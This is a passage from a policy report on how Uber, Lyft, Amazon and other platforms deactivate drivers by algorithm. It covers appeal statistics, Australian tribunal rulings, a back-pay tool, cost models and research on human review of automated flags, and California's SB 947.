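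Both sets of figures could be roughly accurate, because they count different people. Drivers who are still locked out have more reason to answer a survey about deactivation than those who went back to work within a week. The Guild's cases include drivers who lost access over a late vehicle inspection or missing paperwork and returned once they had sorted it out. Uber told Wishnia that it couldn't confirm the 4,000, and that the Guild's cases might include drivers deactivated more than a year earlier. Uber also said that it permanently deactivated fewer than 2% of its New York drivers in the first half of 2025, which Wishnia puts at about 1,500 people. That rate would mean around 3,000 a year, so the Guild's total must include old cases, temporary closures or both, unless 2024 was a much worse year.

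Lyft similarly objected that the Seattle study left out drivers who had asked the company directly for a review. The objection is reasonable, although Lyft did not supply the missing numbers. The 80% figure covers drivers who found the centre, qualified for its help and had a representative, so it can't be used as the success rate of appeals in general, let alone as the share of deactivations that were wrong.

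### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

The reversal rate is the share of appealed decisions that reviewers overturn, while the error rate is the share of all decisions that were wrong. The two can be far apart, as an invented example shows. Suppose a platform deactivates 1,000 drivers, 200 of them wrongly. Half of the wrongly deactivated drivers appeal, as do a tenth of the others:

| | Wrong | Correct | Total |
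|---|---|---|---|
| Deactivations | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Appealed | 100 | 80 | 180 |
| Reversed | 60 | 4 | 64 |
| Still in force | 140 | 796 | 936 |

Reversal rate = 64 / 180 = 36%

Error rate = 200 / 1,000 = 20%

A critic who took the 36% for the error rate would count nearly twice as many mistakes as there were. The company could make the error rate look too low by saying that it reversed only 64 of 1,000 deactivations, or 6.4%. Neither figure shows the 140 wrong decisions that still stand. In 100 of those cases the driver never appealed, and in the other 40 the reviewers got it wrong.

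The reversal rate also changes with the number of people who appeal. If all 1,000 drivers appealed and the reviewers were as accurate as before, they would reverse 120 wrong deactivations and 40 correct ones. The reversal rate would drop to 16%, below the error rate, even though twice as many innocent drivers would get their accounts back. A company that makes appealing easier may therefore see its reversal rate fall even if its reviewers are no stricter and its software is no more accurate.

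Estimating the error rate would require auditing a sample of all 1,000 deactivations, and none of the New York or Seattle figures comes from such an audit.

The same difficulty affects the Seattle study's finding on race. Schwartz and colleagues found that the companies deactivated drivers of colour and white drivers at similar rates, but that drivers of colour regained their accounts more often. They concluded that drivers of colour more often lost their accounts over problems that could be resolved. This is plausible, and several drivers in the focus groups described complaints motivated by racial bias. But the same pattern would appear if white drivers with good cases more often settled matters directly with Uber or Lyft and never came to the centre. Language could cause this difference, because the companies' support is especially hard to use for immigrants who don't read or speak English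 well.

### Rulings in Australia

The Australian rulings are useful because the tribunal publishes its reasons, so outsiders can see what happened between the complaint and the account's closure. The unfair-deactivation rules apply only to accounts closed since 26 February 2025.

The case of Mohammad Shareef Hotak, an Uber driver in Adelaide, began late on 24 March 2025. He said he had told his passengers to stop using drugs in his car and to get out, and that they then assaulted him from behind. A passenger said he had threatened them with a baseball bat. Hotak denied having a weapon, called the emergency number at once and made a report at a police station. The Fair Work Commission's *Mohammad Shareef Hotak v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2025) sets out the dates that followed:

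| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 March | Uber sends a preliminary notice, and Hotak replies in writing the same day |
| 8 April | Uber deactivates him |
| 9 April | He applies to the Commission |
| 24 April | His representative files a new application |
| 19 May | Uber reactivates him just before its response is due |
| 23 September | The Commission orders reactivation and lost pay |

Uber asked Hotak for his side and received it ten days before closing his account, so formally he had a hearing before the decision. But when the case reached the Commission, Uber called no witnesses and accepted that it could not show the deactivation had been fair. It argued instead that the case should end because he was already driving again. The Commission answered that ending it for that reason "would produce unjust consequences", because Uber could then reactivate a driver at any time during proceedings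 and deny them meaningful redress (quoted in the Transport Workers' Union's *Fair Work Commission Orders Lost Pay in Landmark Victory*, 2025). It told the two sides to work out the amount of lost pay between them.

Hotak was off the platform for 41 days, which is fast by Seattle's standards. The ruling took another four months. If he had dropped the case once he was back at work, as many drivers might, there would be no ruling and no order for lost pay.

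In November 2025 the Commission ordered Uber to reactivate another driver, Sajid Saleem Warraich, because the company had not followed the Code (*Sajid Saleem Warraich v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd Trading AS Uber*, 2025). According to FairWork Mate (2026), the Commission noted in a case brought by the delivery worker Zeeshan Aslam Khan that Uber Eats had told him too little about the complaints against him. In May 2026 it ordered Uber to reinstate a driver accused of dangerous driving. Uber had again told the driver too little and had not properly investigated the complaints, according to Sadler's *Uber ordered to reinstate driver accused of dangerous driving* (2026).

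These rulings are mostly about how the companies reached their decisions. A company can treat a driver unfairly by sending a vague notice even if he drove dangerously, so a ruling in the driver's favour doesn't always mean that the passenger's complaint was false. The defects are still worth correcting, because vague notices and poor investigations can also lead to innocent drivers losing their accounts.

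Drivers also lose some appeals for reasons that show little about the original accusation. The Commission dismissed one application because the form was incomplete and the fee hadn't been paid (FairWork Mate's *Application by Simarjot Kaur* (2026)). It dismissed another because the driver's account had been closed since 2020, before the rules applied (FairWork Mate). In a more informative loss, two passengers had separately complained in July 2025 that an Uber driver asked for payment outside the app. The Commission considered the evidence and found that Uber had complied with the Code (FairWork Mate). Two similar complaints from different people are harder to explain away than one, and anyone counting reversals should treat this case differently from the dismissal over an unpaid fee.

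### Working out the lost pay

Reopening an account does nothing about the rent that fell due while it was closed. Washington's appeal process allows for back pay, but someone first has to calculate it. Rao and colleagues, most of them university researchers, spent six months with the Drivers Union developing FareShare, a program that does this. It uses the formula from Seattle's earlier rules:

Lost pay = (earnings in the 84 days before deactivation / 84) × days locked out

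The program then adds interest, at 12% unless the user changes it. For a driver who earned $12,600 in those 12 weeks, an average of $150 a day, it would value a 111-day suspension at $16,650 before interest. The average rightly includes days off, since the driver would also have taken days off during the suspension. But the formula doesn't subtract the fuel the driver didn't buy or anything earned on another app, as Abdella did with Lyft. It also underestimates the losses of a driver who was ill for part of the 12 weeks or lost the account just before the busy season.

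Before FareShare, union staff photographed the driver's weekly earnings on the phone screen, typed the figures into a spreadsheet and worked out the interest separately. If the company had locked the driver out completely, staff could not photograph the earnings. With FareShare, drivers sign in to their Uber or Lyft accounts and agree to share their data, and an outside company, Argyle, transfers the trip records, usually within a day.

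The trial ran from 31 December 2024 to 31 March 2025. 122 users connected 178 accounts, and the records came through for 143. The other 35 (20%), mostly Uber accounts, failed. When the connection worked, sign-up took two or three minutes instead of the 20 to 25 needed for screenshots, and a lawyer could produce a report in about two minutes instead of two to three hours. Staff kept taking screenshots because the lawyers wanted a second source and didn't yet fully trust the program, so the union has saved less time than this.

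The sign-up frightened some drivers. Uber's security system emailed one a warning about a login from Chicago, and he worried that he would lose his account again. The consent form, which the universities required, also confused people, especially those who read little English.

The researchers measured how long the paperwork took, not whether drivers recovered more money or got it sooner. The money may be the bigger problem. The union says it has helped more than 1,400 drivers return to work and won about $3.5 million for drivers, or about $2,500 per reactivated driver. That is less than 17 days' pay for the driver in the example. Some of the 1,400 were probably owed nothing, for instance because their licence really had expired, so those with good claims must have received more on average. But the median suspension in the Seattle data was 111 days, so many of them probably still settled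 for a fraction of what they had lost.

The lawyers used the trip records in a way the designers had not planned. When a company's account of a case omitted a disputed trip in Vancouver, Washington, the lawyers checked the latitude and longitude in FareShare and confirmed that the driver had made the trip.

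## What a review costs and who pays for a mistake

When a company wrongly closes a driver's account, the driver loses an income, and the company loses someone who may be easy to replace. Whether checking a flag before acting on it is worth the cost depends largely on which of these losses are counted.

The model below covers a single flag that will lead to a dismissal unless a reviewer stops it. All the figures are invented.

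| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| e | Chance that the flag is wrong | 0.1 |
| r | Chance that the reviewer catches a wrong flag | 0.6 |
| H | Loss from a wrongful sanction | see below |
| c | Cost of the review | $15 |
| d | Cost of delaying a justified sanction | $20 |
| q | Chance that the reviewer wrongly clears a justified case | 0.05 |
| L | Loss from wrongly clearing one | $200 |

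Review before effect pays if:

e × r × H > c + (1 − e)(d + q × L)

The left side is what the review saves on average. It prevents a loss only if the flag is wrong and the reviewer notices, which happens 6% of the time. The right side is what the review costs. The company pays the reviewer for every flag, and for the 90% that are justified it also bears the delay and a small risk of letting a real violation go:

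15 + 0.9 × (20 + 0.05 × 200) = $42

Suppose it costs the company $300 to replace a dismissed driver, and the driver loses $3,000 in income before finding other work. The saving is then:

Counting only the company's loss: 0.06 × 300 = $18

Counting both losses: 0.06 × 3,300 = $198

A company that looks only at its own costs will skip the review, because even a reviewer who caught every wrong flag would save it only $30 per case. But the same review saves the company and the driver together nearly five times what it costs. Review would be worthwhile for the company alone if it lost at least $700 from each wrongful dismissal, or if its software were much worse, with more than 21% of flags wrong. If the driver's loss is also counted, review is worthwhile once 2.2% of flags are wrong.

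Former Amazon managers used similar reasoning when they said it was cheaper to trust the algorithms than to investigate mistaken firings. They may have been right about Amazon's costs.

The result depends on what the driver allegedly did. If a wrongly cleared driver might cause a crash, L could be $5,000 instead of $200. The right side would then be $258, and checking before acting would cost more than it saves, even counting the driver's income. In such cases it makes more sense to suspend the driver first and check immediately afterwards. But an innocent driver who normally earns $150 a day would lose $1,500 in a ten-day suspension, half of what the review was meant to save.

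### One setting, thousands of trips

The same reasoning gives a different answer for routes. Suppose a wrong stop time costs $5 per trip in overtime and late arrivals, with the same 10% chance of an error and 60% chance of catching it. Checking one trip saves 30 cents on average, which pays for 36 seconds of a planner's time at $30 an hour.

But if 20,000 trips use the same stop time, a single check of that setting protects all of them:

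20,000 × 0.1 × 0.6 × $5 = $6,000

Having a planner ride along with a stopwatch for a 40-hour week costs $1,200 in wages, so the check easily pays for itself. One measurement is enough because every trip contains the same mistake. Likewise, a planner who wrongly changes a good setting spoils all 20,000 trips, so the company should try the new value on a few routes first.

Reviewing sanctions seldom offers this saving. A supervisor who watches a clip and sees a car cut in front of one van learns nothing about the next driver's alert, so the company has to pay for another review.

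Some false flags, however, share a cause. Michigan's faulty wage rule, for example, led to almost 5,000 wrong fraud findings in one batch of cases. Someone could have found the fault by checking a few cases by hand. It is therefore cheapest to test the rules behind the flags first, and then have reviewers check whatever depends on the individual case.

### Choosing which flags to review

Under review by exception, a company has to decide which flags deserve a reviewer's time. Picking the most doubtful ones seems natural but ignores the stakes. A better ranking divides the expected saving by the minutes the review takes. These figures are again invented, and leave out the costs of delay and of wrongly clearing someone:

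| Sanction | Chance the flag is wrong | Loss if it is | Minutes to review | Saving per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | 5% | $3,300 | 30 | $3.30 |
| Lost bonus | 30% | $100 | 5 | $3.60 |
| Verbal warning | 40% | $10 | 5 | $0.48 |

If reviewers ranked the cases only by how doubtful each decision is, they would check the warning first and the dismissal last. But the warning can wait when cases are ranked by how much each minute of review saves, and the other two are about equally urgent.

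Staff time limits how many cases people can review. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) work out when a system should pass a case to a person if the reviewers have a queue. It should do this only if the expected harm from the machine's error outweighs the burden of the review, including the extra waiting it causes. As the queue grows, a case must be more doubtful to justify review.

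In the dismissal example, suppose one reviewer closes one case a day and nine are already waiting. A new case then waits ten days instead of one. If the cost of delay grows in proportion, d rises from $20 to $200 and the right side from $42 to $204, slightly more than the $198 that the review saves. This is mostly a reason to hire a second reviewer, which would cut the wait to about five days, and review would again save more than it costs.

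Long queues may also make the reviews worse. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that very frequent or rushed approval requests can lower the quality of review. If overwork cut the catch rate from 60% to 12%, the review in the example would lose money even counting the driver's income. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) proposes a rule for passing cases to a person that accounts for how much work they have already done. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) addresses how to divide fraud cases among several reviewers who each have limited time.

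All this depends on knowing how doubtful each flag is. A confidence score is well calibrated if, for example, 90% of the flags given 90% confidence are right. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) show how serious the consequences of a poor score can be. They had 16 AI systems answer 750 questions about hospital patients' records and state their confidence in each answer. Answers with confidence below a cutoff would go to a human reviewer.

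Without human review, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To meet a 76% reliability target with a safety margin, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of its cases and Sonnet 5 needed it for 29.6%. Sonnet 5's stated confidence better distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence values, and no cutoff short of reviewing every case met the requirement. A buyer who compared only accuracy would have missed the resulting differences in staff costs.

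The researchers assumed, without testing it, that reviewers would correctly settle 90% of the cases they received. GPT-5.4 would have missed the target if reviewers had correctly settled fewer than about 80%. The 90% figure seems optimistic given how people have done in other experiments, especially on cases the AI finds hard.

Overconfident scores are particularly dangerous because the error can go undetected. If the software rates a group of flags as 95% certain when only 80% are right, and the company sends none of them to a reviewer, it never finds out. Saketos and colleagues address this by using a worst-case estimate for each confidence level until reviewers have checked enough cases at that level. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) describes the same problem on social media, where moderators see only the posts that the software passes to them. Saketos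 and colleagues tested their method on mathematics and medical exam questions and assumed that the human experts were always right, which can't be assumed of supervisors.

A simpler precaution is to review a random sample of the confident flags as well. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, offer a rule for dividing such checks between groups, which for a disciplinary audit might be types of flag. The number of checks in each group should be proportional to:

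√(importance × remaining uncertainty / cost per check)

A group with four times the uncertainty gets twice as many checks. The method has to estimate that uncertainty as it goes. On a real survey of 68 questions, it matched the accuracy of an even split with up to 4.5% fewer human answers. The saving is so small that a company could probably sample every type of flag equally. The rule is also designed for estimating averages, so it can show that many distraction alerts are wrong but not which driver to clear.

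Instead of using scores, a company can also select decisions for review by category, for instance by having a person review every dismissal. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) points out that people tend to divide work with machines by category because they can't see all the relevant facts in each case. The method is crude, but no dismissal can skip review because of an overconfident score.

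The best evidence for leaving high-confidence cases to the machine is a fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026). Participants judged whether statements were true after seeing an AI's estimate. When the AI gave a high-confidence estimate, they did worse than if they had followed it, mainly because they trusted their own judgment too much. The best policy was to automate those cases and give people the uncertain ones. In a second round, each of the five policies tested had an accuracy within 1.6 percentage points of what the researchers had predicted.

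The researchers used GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. When they recalculated the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of mid-2026, people still received some of the cases, but the best combination of people and AI was negligibly more accurate than the AI alone.

This is a serious challenge to human review, though less so for disciplinary flags. The calculation assumes well-calibrated scores and treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. Fact-checking also relies on information that an AI can look up. A delivery record may not show that the gate was locked, and even a better model would lack that information unless somebody asked the driver or rang the building.

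### Who should have the final say

The reviewer's catch rate has been fixed in the model so far, but reviewers choose how hard to look. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) examine how a company should divide authority between an AI and an employee who chooses how much effort to put in.

In their model, the AI finds the company's best option with probability E. The employee finds out what the options are worth with probability x, which rises with effort. If the employee has the final say, the AI's choice goes ahead only when the employee has found nothing, and if the AI has it, the reverse. With the simplest cost of effort that the paper considers, the employee chooses:

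x = 1 − βE with the final say

x = 1 − E without it

β measures how well the company's preferred option suits the employee. Because β is at most 1, employees work at least as hard when they have the final say as when they don't. In both cases, they work less as the AI improves.

A better AI can even leave the company worse off. Let α be the value to the company of the employee's preferred option, with the company's own preferred option worth 1. If the AI has the final say, the company gets on average:

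E + (1 − E)² × α

With α = 0.8, this value is 0.8 if the company has no AI. An AI that finds the best option 30% of the time lowers it to 0.69, because the employee reduces their effort by more than the AI makes up for. The AI has to succeed 75% of the time before the value returns to 0.8.

Athey and colleagues conclude that a company may prefer an AI that is less reliable than it could be, or one whose choices the employee dislikes enough to work harder to pre-empt them. This would be a bad policy for discipline, because drivers would suffer from the mistakes that kept supervisors alert. The model leaves out that harm because it counts only the gains to the company and the employee, who in this case is the supervisor.

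The size of the effect is also uncertain because the paper is purely theoretical. Agarwal and colleagues found that people made less effort when they saw a confident prediction, but the drop was too small to justify hiding the prediction.

Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarizes related research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on what it costs to keep reviewers attentive. As errors become rarer, the pay needed to keep people looking for them rises sharply, and a company may rationally give up on review. A small calculation shows why. Suppose careful checking costs a reviewer $15 worth of effort per flag, and the company pays only for false flags caught. The reward per catch has to be at least:

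15 / (0.1 × 0.6) = $250 if 10% of flags are wrong

15 / (0.01 × 0.6) = $2,500 if 1% are wrong

If the company plants enough known false flags to keep the share of wrong ones at 10%, the reward can stay at $250 however good the software becomes. The reviewer then spends some time on invented cases, but that is surely better than buying worse software to keep reviewers attentive.

How carefully a reviewer checks depends on more than pay. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which is about people who check code written by AI, argues that skimming is rational when the consequences of a missed fault feel remote. It cites research in which people checked more carefully when checking took less effort or when they were more aware of an error's consequences. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says that overriding the machine should not harm the reviewer's career. A supervisor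 with a target of 40 cases a day has a reason to approve flags even if everyone agrees that wrongful dismissals are bad.

### The case against reviewing everything

The most obvious objection to reviewing every case is delay. Most flags may be right, in which case review delays many justified sanctions to catch a few unjustified ones. The delay matters little for a warning about late deliveries but a great deal for drunk driving.

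Reviewers are also inconsistent. Suppose two drivers receive the same false flag at the same locked gate, and each has a 60% chance that the reviewer will notice the mistake. The chance that one keeps the job and the other loses it is:

2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48%

The driver who was dismissed has good reason to feel cheated. But without review, both drivers would have lost their jobs, which would have been consistent but worse. The company could reduce the unfairness by reopening every flag at an address once a reviewer finds that the gate there was locked.

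Small firms have a stronger complaint. Suppose training a reviewer and keeping records costs $5,000 a year. A company with 10,000 flags a year would pay 50 cents per flag, but a delivery company with 20 would pay $250. That would bring the cost of each review to $292, more than the $198 it saves. The owner of a small company may know the drivers well enough to use a less formal process. Where a large company supplies the software and sets the rules, as Amazon does for its delivery partners, that company could do the reviews more cheaply.

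Software could also do some of the reviewing cheaply, but not necessarily well. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested language models as overseers of other AI systems' work. The models missed 1.4% of the flawed work but rejected 39% of the correct work. When they also saw a detailed account of how the work had been done, they missed none of the flawed work but rejected 60% of the correct work. If an AI reviewer rejected 39% of justified dismissals, its mistakes would cost the company in the example about $70 per flag, more than twice what the company could gain, even if the review itself were free and instant.

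The most persuasive alternative to review is to fix the software. Suppose the company handles 10,000 flags a year, 1,000 of them wrong. Reviewing every flag would cost $420,000 and stop 600 wrongful dismissals, or $700 for each one stopped. A repair that removed 500 of the false flags would be the better buy if it cost less than $350,000 a year. The company saves $300 in replacement costs for every mistake avoided, so it might spend up to $150,000 a year on the repair, but it would never pay $700 per mistake for reviews.

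Review would still be useful after the software was repaired, because about 5% of the remaining 9,500 flags would be wrong. If the driver's income counts, reviewing a flag would save $104 on average and cost $43. Doing the repair first and then the review would be sensible, partly because reviewers' findings show what needs repairing next.

### What changes the company's calculation

In the example, the company skips the review because the driver bears $3,000 of the $3,300 loss. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect this kind of gap to spread through the economy. They argue that the cost of automating a task keeps falling while the cost of verifying the result is tied to human time, so companies profit from using unverified systems and leaving others with the risk. They recommend liability rules that make companies bear that risk. Their theory mainly concerns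 AI agents whose work is very hard to check. A disciplinary flag is often easy to check by watching a clip or making a phone call, so the main problem here is who pays for the mistake.

Liability can lead the company to review dismissals even if it shifts only part of the driver's loss. The company reviews once a wrongful dismissal costs it $700. It already loses $300, so it would have to bear $400 of the driver's $3,000 loss, or about 13%. If one wrongly dismissed driver in five recovered the full amount, a review would save the company $54 on average, and the company would pay the $42 to carry it out. If only one in ten did, the review would save $36, and the company would not pay for it. Anything that makes claims harder to win, such as a company's refusal to disclose the evidence, can therefore make careful review unprofitable. A proposed EU directive would have adjusted civil procedure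 to the difficulty of obtaining evidence about AI, but the Commission withdrew it in February 2025, according to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026).

A company gains from reviewers who catch mistakes if it has to pay for every wrongful dismissal. But if it has to pay only when nobody reviewed the case, the cheapest response is to have someone click "approve".

A penalty works in much the same way, except that the money usually goes to the state and the driver may get nothing. Its effect depends on how likely the company is to be caught. If a regulator discovers one in a hundred wrongful dismissals, it would have to set the fine at $40,000 to add $400 to the expected cost of each dismissal. If it discovered one in ten by inspecting records, a $4,000 fine would be enough.

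The $300 depends on worker turnover. If a school district has too few bus drivers and needs weeks to train another, losing one might cost it $2,000. A review then saves the district $120 on average, so it has a reason to check even if no law or union requires it. A company with plenty of applicants has no such reason. It also loses little by dismissing someone who would probably have left the next month anyway. When jobs are scarce, the company can replace workers most cheaply, and the workers it dismisses take longest to find other work.

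In principle, workers could bargain for review. In the example, reviewing a flag is worth $180 to the drivers and costs the company $24 more than it saves. Drivers who understood this would accept slightly lower pay in exchange for careful reviews, and both sides would gain.

An individual driver can hardly make such a deal. Drivers don't know how often the software is wrong, and a company that promises careful review can save money by doing it carelessly. A union is in a better position because it can demand a contract that requires corroboration, as the Teamsters did at UPS, and it handles enough cases to notice if managers stop looking at the evidence.

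## What the law requires before and after the decision

An individual driver can rarely bargain for a careful review, but a law can require one. Since 2024, California, the European Union and Australia have adopted rules that apply when software is involved in a dismissal or account closure. The rules differ in whom they protect, whether a person must review the case before the worker loses the job, and how much the reviewer must do.

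### California's SB 947

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), applies to any "automated decision system". It defines this as a computational process, such as one based on data analytics or machine learning, that produces a score, classification or recommendation, assists or replaces human judgment, and materially affects people. A program that ranks drivers probably qualifies, but an ordinary database does not, so a manager who only looks up how many parcels came back late may be outside the law.

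An employer may not rely solely on such a system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If it relies primarily on the system, it must "direct a human to corroborate the decision". The reviewer can use the data behind the system's output or other evidence, such as personnel files, supervisors' evaluations and interviews with witnesses. If the employer cannot corroborate the output, or the reviewer concludes that it is "inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading", the employer may not use it for the decision.

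The employer must also send a separate written notice when it tells the employee about the decision. The notice must state that the employer relied primarily on the system and that a human corroborated the output, and give contact details for a person who can explain more. The employee can then ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of their own data that the system used.

The notice must report a completed review, so the review must happen before the employee learns of the decision. In most cases, SB 947 therefore requires the review before the decision takes effect. But the law does not define "discipline", so an employer might still let software suspend someone immediately and argue that the suspension was a precaution rather than discipline.

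The reviewer's conclusion is binding, which is the best feature of the law. If another car had just cut in front of the van, a reviewer could reasonably call a following-distance alert misleading. The employer could not then use the alert to dismiss the driver, even if a senior manager disagreed. However, the reviewer does not have to check whether there was another car or ask the driver what happened. In the Amsterdam case against Uber, an interview seems to have made the difference between a real review and a nominal one.

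"Primarily relies" is also undefined, as a commentary in the National Law Review (2026) notes. If software flags a driver for six late deliveries and a manager dismisses him after also reading an old complaint in his file, the employer can argue that it relied mainly on the manager's judgment. If a court agrees, the employer owed the driver no corroboration, notice or description of his data.

Once the evidence shows that an employer used such a system to make a disciplinary decision, the law shifts the burden of proof to the employer, which must show either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This is fair because the employer has the records. But somebody first has to discover that software played a part, and employers do not have to disclose their systems in advance. Only employers that admit they relied primarily on a system give notice, so a driver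 dismissed by one that denies it may never learn that there was anything to challenge.

A reviewer may also corroborate a flag with the same data that produced it. This could work well for a camera alert, because the clip may show that the driver was scratching his beard rather than holding a phone. Checking the same data would have done little for Stephen Normandin in Phoenix, even if the law had covered him, because the records of his failed deliveries were accurate. The UPS contract is probably stricter, since it requires direct observation or other corroborating evidence before most discharges.

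SB 947 may not cover one of the cases its author used to argue for it. The Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026) describes a Californian software developer whose employer's system dismissed him because of a data error. The system locked him out of the office and his workstation, and he missed three weeks' pay before the company fixed the problem. The law excludes "identity and access management tools", which control who can enter a building or log in. A wrong entry in a personnel database is not obviously a score or recommendation either.

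### The $500 penalty

An employer that breaks the law faces a civil penalty of $500 per violation. This is small next to a driver's lost income, but it may matter more than it seems to. In the earlier worked example, a proper review of a proposed dismissal cost the company $42 and saved it $18 in replacement costs, so skipping the review was worth $24. If each dismissal without a review counts as one violation, the penalty removes that advantage once the chance of being caught reaches:

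24 / 500 = 4.8%

The figure is low because the penalty applies to every unreviewed dismissal, including justified ones. The company would have to be caught far more often if it paid only when the dismissal was wrong. But a token review costs almost nothing, and the penalty will deter a company from choosing one only if the authorities can tell it from a real review. SB 947 does not specify what records would prove that a reviewer had corroborated a decision.

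The state may be unable to catch even 5% of uncorroborated dismissals. Workers can't sue under the law themselves, so they depend on the Labor Commissioner, the state attorney general or local prosecutors to enforce it (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*, 2026). For a similar bill in 2025, the commissioner's office expected to spend at least $603,000 in the first year, and said it would need more money if it received more than a few dozen complaints a year. If California employers made 10,000 uncorroborated dismissals a year (an invented number), catching 5% would mean 500 cases.

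Other remedies could make breaking the law more expensive. Courts can award punitive damages and legal fees in some actions. The National Law Review commentary predicts that employees will also try to bring claims under California's Private Attorneys General Act, which lets workers seek civil penalties for Labor Code violations. If courts allow these claims, enforcement would no longer depend entirely on the state's budget.

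### The bill Newsom vetoed

SB 947 was Democratic state senator McNerney's second attempt. Newsom vetoed the first, SB 7, in October 2025. That bill covered employees and independent contractors, and dismissals and deactivations, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 7* (2025). Its definition of an employment-related decision included schedules, job tasks and the assignment of work.

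SB 7 would have required employers to notify workers at least 30 days before introducing software for such decisions, keep a list of the systems they used, and describe any quotas those systems set or measured. It would have barred employers from using customer ratings as the only or main data for employment decisions.

The notice rules would probably have covered some route-planning software, but the bill required a human reviewer only for discipline, termination and deactivation. A driver might have learned that a program assigned the routes, even though the employer could still have issued every route without human review.

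In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 7 imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using even harmless tools, instead of addressing specific misuse. He also thought restricting customer ratings would remove a useful way to reward good employees. He wanted to see how well forthcoming state privacy regulations worked, since they would partly cover automated discipline and dismissals. He shared the concern about such decisions and did not criticize human review itself.

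His point about notices has some merit, because a general announcement that a company uses scheduling software does not help a driver contest a particular flag. But with advance notice, workers would have known which systems existed, which employees must now discover for themselves before the burden of proof shifts under SB 947. The objection to the ratings rule is stronger, because the bill restricted both bonuses based on good reviews and dismissals based on bad ones, and the bonuses do much less harm.

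Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce also argued that customer reviews may be the only measure of a contractor's performance, and that a worker with a right to correct data could rewrite every record of a late arrival. The Assembly removed the right to correct errors before passing SB 7. The groups argued that complying with SB 947 would be expensive and that any misstep could lead to litigation, even for the smallest employers. Companies including Uber and Lyft opposed that bill.

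The new bill started out demanding more of the reviewer than SB 7 had, but it did not stay that way. An analysis for the California Legislature describes a draft from March 2026 under which even software that merely assisted a decision would have triggered an investigation:

| Version | When a reviewer is required | What the reviewer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| SB 7, 2025 | The employer relies primarily on the output | Review the output and any other relevant information |
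| SB 947, March 2026 | The output assists the decision | Investigate independently and compile supporting information |
| SB 947, June 2026 | The employer relies primarily on the output | Investigate independently |
| SB 947 as enacted | The employer relies primarily on the output | Corroborate the decision with the data behind the output or other information |

Someone asked to corroborate a decision sees the machine's answer before examining what happened, as an investigator would. People who see a machine's answer first tend to accept too many of its mistakes, so requiring only corroboration could lower the share of wrong flags that reviewers catch. But fully investigating every written warning would be expensive, and employers might have done all the investigations badly. It would have been a reasonable compromise to keep the investigation for dismissals and allow corroboration for lesser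 penalties.

Workers also lost some of their access to evidence. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026) examines the June draft, which gave workers a copy of up to 12 months of their data, as well as the system's specific output and any supporting information the employer had used. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), which tracks the bill's versions, shows that later amendments replaced the copy with a description. A description may tell a driver that the employer used "delivery completion data", but the driver needs dates and addresses to explain a failed delivery.

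The same amendments replaced "worker" with "employee" and removed "deactivation" from nearly the whole bill, but left it in the clause on the burden of proof. It looks like a leftover, because the corroboration rules mention only disciplinary and termination decisions. A driver's lawyer may well try to use the word anyway.

### Would it protect Amazon's drivers?

SB 947 probably doesn't protect a Flex driver as long as the law treats him as an independent contractor. Another commentary in the National Law Review (2026) lists the removal of contractors among the main differences from SB 7. Since earlier versions expressly covered contractors, a court would find it hard to interpret SB 947 as still covering them.

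Amazon's contract alone does not settle whether a Flex driver is an employee. California generally presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company shows that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business, and has an independent trade in the same kind of work. Delivering Amazon's parcels is hard to describe as outside Amazon's usual business, so a Flex driver could argue that he is an employee. If he won, permanently closing his account would presumably be a termination, whatever Amazon called it.

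Ride-hailing drivers can't easily make that argument. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, voters classified them as independent contractors through Proposition 22 in 2020, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the measure. Proposition 22 also covers some app-based delivery work. Before a Flex driver could rely on SB 947, a court would have to decide whether Proposition 22 covers people who collect parcels from Amazon's own stations.

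The van drivers have a much better case, because the delivery companies employ them. If a company's owner dismisses a driver mainly because of camera alerts or an Amazon score, the owner must have someone corroborate the decision. Watching the clips would probably be enough, and would still be an improvement for drivers whose managers act on the alert count alone.

SB 947 might apply to Amazon as well. It defines an employer to include anyone who "directly or indirectly" exercises control over a person's wages, hours or working conditions. Amazon does not sign the drivers' employment contracts, but it sets the standards and calculates the scores. If Amazon barred a driver from delivering its parcels, the driver could argue that Amazon had made the termination decision and owed him a review. Amazon could reply that the delivery company was still free to give him other work. No court has yet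 ruled on this definition.

The law is harder to apply to lost bonuses. The privacy committee's analysis gives the example of delivery drivers who lost bonuses after cameras penalized them for being cut off by other cars. But if a formula lowers the bonus when a driver's score drops, the employer can say that it has not disciplined anyone, so the enacted law may not prevent this harm.

Both SB 947 and their union contract should protect UPS drivers in California. The law exempts workers under a collective agreement only if the agreement explicitly waives the law's provisions and provides protection from algorithmic management, among other conditions. The UPS contract dates from 2023, so it could not have waived a 2026 law unless the two sides have since amended it.

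### The European Union's Platform Work Directive

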